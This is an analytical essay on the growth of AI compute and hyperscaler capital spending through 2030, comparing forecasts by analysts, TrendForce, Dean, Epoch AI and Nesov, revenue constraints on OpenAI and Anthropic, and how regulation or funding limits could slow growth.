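Analysts made a similar mistake about 2026. In December 2025 their consensus forecast for 2026 spending was $527 billion, and they expected quarterly growth to slow from 75% to 25% by the end of that year. By August they had raised the forecast to $794 billion. Third-quarter spending by the four largest companies was still 84% higher than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

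Supply-chain specialists' forecasts were no better. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied that capital spending would grow about 24% in 2026. TrendForce's growth forecast had risen to 61% by February and 106% by October, although it had added ByteDance to its list of companies in the meantime.

Analysts have raised their 2027 spending estimates for the five hyperscalers even further, by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade, according to *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026). They once expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion in 2027 and now expect $301 billion.

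If the current consensus for 2027 is too low by the same proportion as the earlier ones, the hyperscalers will spend $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion that year instead of $1.1 trillion. The flat line after 2027 is also unreliable as a precise forecast. But these errors all come from one boom, so we can infer little from them about how it will end. In Vanguard's figures, spending fell 3% in 2023 after two years of growth, a drop that extending the trend would not have predicted.

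### Will the money buy as much compute?

Part of the extra spending reflects higher memory prices. Contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, the two increases would make the same memory about six times as expensive.

TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as that expenditure rises by half. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. The 68% may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that all of a site's computer hardware, including memory, makes up that share of construction costs. Even so, a large rise in spending in 2027 could add much less compute than the same rise did in 2025.

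TrendForce's shipment forecasts are less extreme. The firm expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but the number of servers by only 36%, so the average price would rise by about 40%. For sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold, as they have since 2024, the average server would need to be 1.8 times as powerful. Nvidia's Rubin chips might make that possible if customers get enough of them early in the year.

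### Three forecasts of compute

Forecasts of compute reach different growth rates depending on whether their authors start from factories, past trends or money.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) based his projection on chip manufacturing. He estimated that the area of silicon produced for AI chips would grow 1.65-fold a year and that computing power per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold a year, giving the world 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This may be slightly low, since sales are on course for about 125 million.

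Dean underestimated the cost by more. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment at about $1 trillion in 2026. Goldman's figure also covers some suppliers, but the comparison suggests compute has been more expensive than Dean assumed. After 2027, he expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in production to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip design kept improving at the same rate, annual production of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

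Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. It forecasts that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on hardware costing around $200 billion. The thousandfold increase it projects would give 5 × 10^29 FLOP if counted from Grok 4, so the 2030 figure is uncertain by a factor of five.

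In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) argues that rising costs could limit the growth of AI compute. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training system was growing 3.55-fold a year and its cost 2.35-fold. The system OpenAI was building at Abilene for 2026 would cost about $25 billion. If costs kept growing at the same rate, its successor in 2028 would cost $140 billion and the 2030 system $770 billion. He considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but the 2030 figure plausible only if AI has become far more capable by then.

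Once funding stops rising, computing power grows only through better chips, and growth slows to 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that training compute could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but that the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

Commenters on Nesov's essay questioned how much growth would fall. One estimated that it would fall only to 1.56-fold, because factories would still be expanding. Another expected Nvidia's profit margin to shrink, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even removing 60% of a system's cost would save less than three of the 22 years.

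Nesov's forecast and Epoch AI's are closer than their conclusions suggest. Nesov's 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Two more years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would bring that to about 10^29, the lower of Epoch AI's two figures for 2030. Nesov expects developers to get most of the way there by 2028 and then slow down, while Epoch AI expects steady growth.

Recent evidence suggests slower early growth than Nesov projected. He thought the Abilene system could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Epoch AI expects the largest sites at the start of 2028 to have about a quarter of the computing power he projected for the 2028 system, although a developer could combine several sites.

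| Forecast | Starting point | What it implies for 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Past trends | Largest training run grows 4- to 5-fold a year; world's installed compute grows 2.3-fold |
| Dean | Chip factories | Computing power produced each year grows about 1.7-fold |
| Nesov | Funding | Largest training system grows 3.55-fold a year until funding levels off around 2028, then 1.4-fold |
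| Analyst consensus, from Vanguard | Company budgets | Spending is flat; compute bought each year grows 1.3- to 1.5-fold |

### Can revenue lift the ceiling?

The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will earn money. Nesov assumes funding will level off unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Epoch AI thinks investors would have good reason to keep paying if AI could automate a meaningful share of the work people do on computers.

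OpenAI's accounts indicate how fast its revenue would have to grow on each path. Suppose compute eventually takes 55% of its revenue, as it did at Anthropic in early 2026. On the slower path, OpenAI would need $760 billion of revenue in 2030 to cover the $418 billion bill. It now earns about $40 billion a year, so its revenue would have to roughly double every year. If the bill kept tripling, OpenAI would need about $820 billion of revenue by 2028, and its revenue would have to grow 4.5-fold in each of the next two years.

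The faster rate is conceivable given OpenAI's recent growth. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, and four such quarters would multiply it almost fivefold. But very few companies have grown that fast for even one year from such a large base, and OpenAI would have to do it for two.

Developers' revenue projections have been unreliable. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) reports that Anthropic's base case was $12 billion of revenue for all of 2027, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion. In 2025, OpenAI was projecting revenue of $100 billion to $125 billion for 2029, with growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

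Heninger also shows why investors' money can't replace revenue for long. He found that the total capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing 2.2- to 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, the three would have raised about $23 trillion by July 2030 and more than the world's current wealth by 2033. So far investors have kept up with that trend. Anthropic had raised about $30 billion by September 2025, and Heninger's trend would have taken it to about $117 billion by October 2026, but it had raised $141 billion.

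Faster economic growth would raise the ceiling. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work, and optimal investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. A tenth is currently about $11 trillion a year. But a bill that tripled annually from $50 billion would reach that level in 4.9 years, only 1.2 years after passing $3 trillion. Fourfold growth in compute could last well into the 2030s only if world output grew at unprecedented rates or chips improved much faster than they do now.

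### What would a slowdown look like?

Suppose the world has 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 75 million that companies bought that year, and spending then levels off. The table also assumes that price-performance improves 1.3-fold each year and that old chips keep working.

| End of year | Stock with flat spending | Growth in the year | Stock if growth stays at 2.5-fold |
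|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 million | | 125 million |
| 2028 | 220 million | 1.8-fold | 310 million |
| 2029 | 350 million | 1.6-fold | 780 million |
| 2030 | 510 million | 1.5-fold | 1,950 million |

The world would have four times as much compute after three years instead of nearly 16 times as much. Even if companies halved their spending in 2028, the world's stock would still grow by almost 40% that year. A leading developer could also grow faster than the total, and its capacity would still double every year if it doubled its share of the world's compute between 2027 and 2030.

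Total spending can also hide changes in AI spending. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, even though the hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell slightly. Companies could move money from ordinary servers to AI chips then, but AI already takes most of their budgets, so they couldn't make up for a flat budget that way again.

Suppliers would probably notice a slowdown first. Goldman Sachs looks for early signs in memory prices, the rental prices of AI chips, and imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2026 all its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022, which suggested that no slowdown was close.

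Models might keep improving at the usual speed for some time after growth in compute slows. A commenter on Nesov's essay pointed out that developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems and can still find better algorithms with the compute they have. If growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected slower progress to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. This is an informal guess, but if it is right, a developer could lose its ability to expand some years before its customers noticed.

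### Could growth end by choice or by law?

Developers or governments might also slow the growth of compute before a lack of money does. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change of mood among investors as two of the most credible reasons for a break in the trend.

The proposals of 2026 are milder than a halt. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

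Waits of that length would slow growth only modestly. If the largest training run would otherwise grow fivefold every 12 months, and the wait stretched each fivefold step to 14 or 15 months, growth would fall to between 3.6- and 4-fold a year. It would fall less if developers kept preparing the next run while they waited.

Rules on training would also affect spending on compute less than they affect training itself. Anthropic has to pay for the compute in its existing contracts whatever it trains, and it could use idle chips to serve customers. A law would reduce spending much more if it restricted new data centres or kept stronger models off the market, because developers are counting on revenue from those models to pay for the compute they have ordered.
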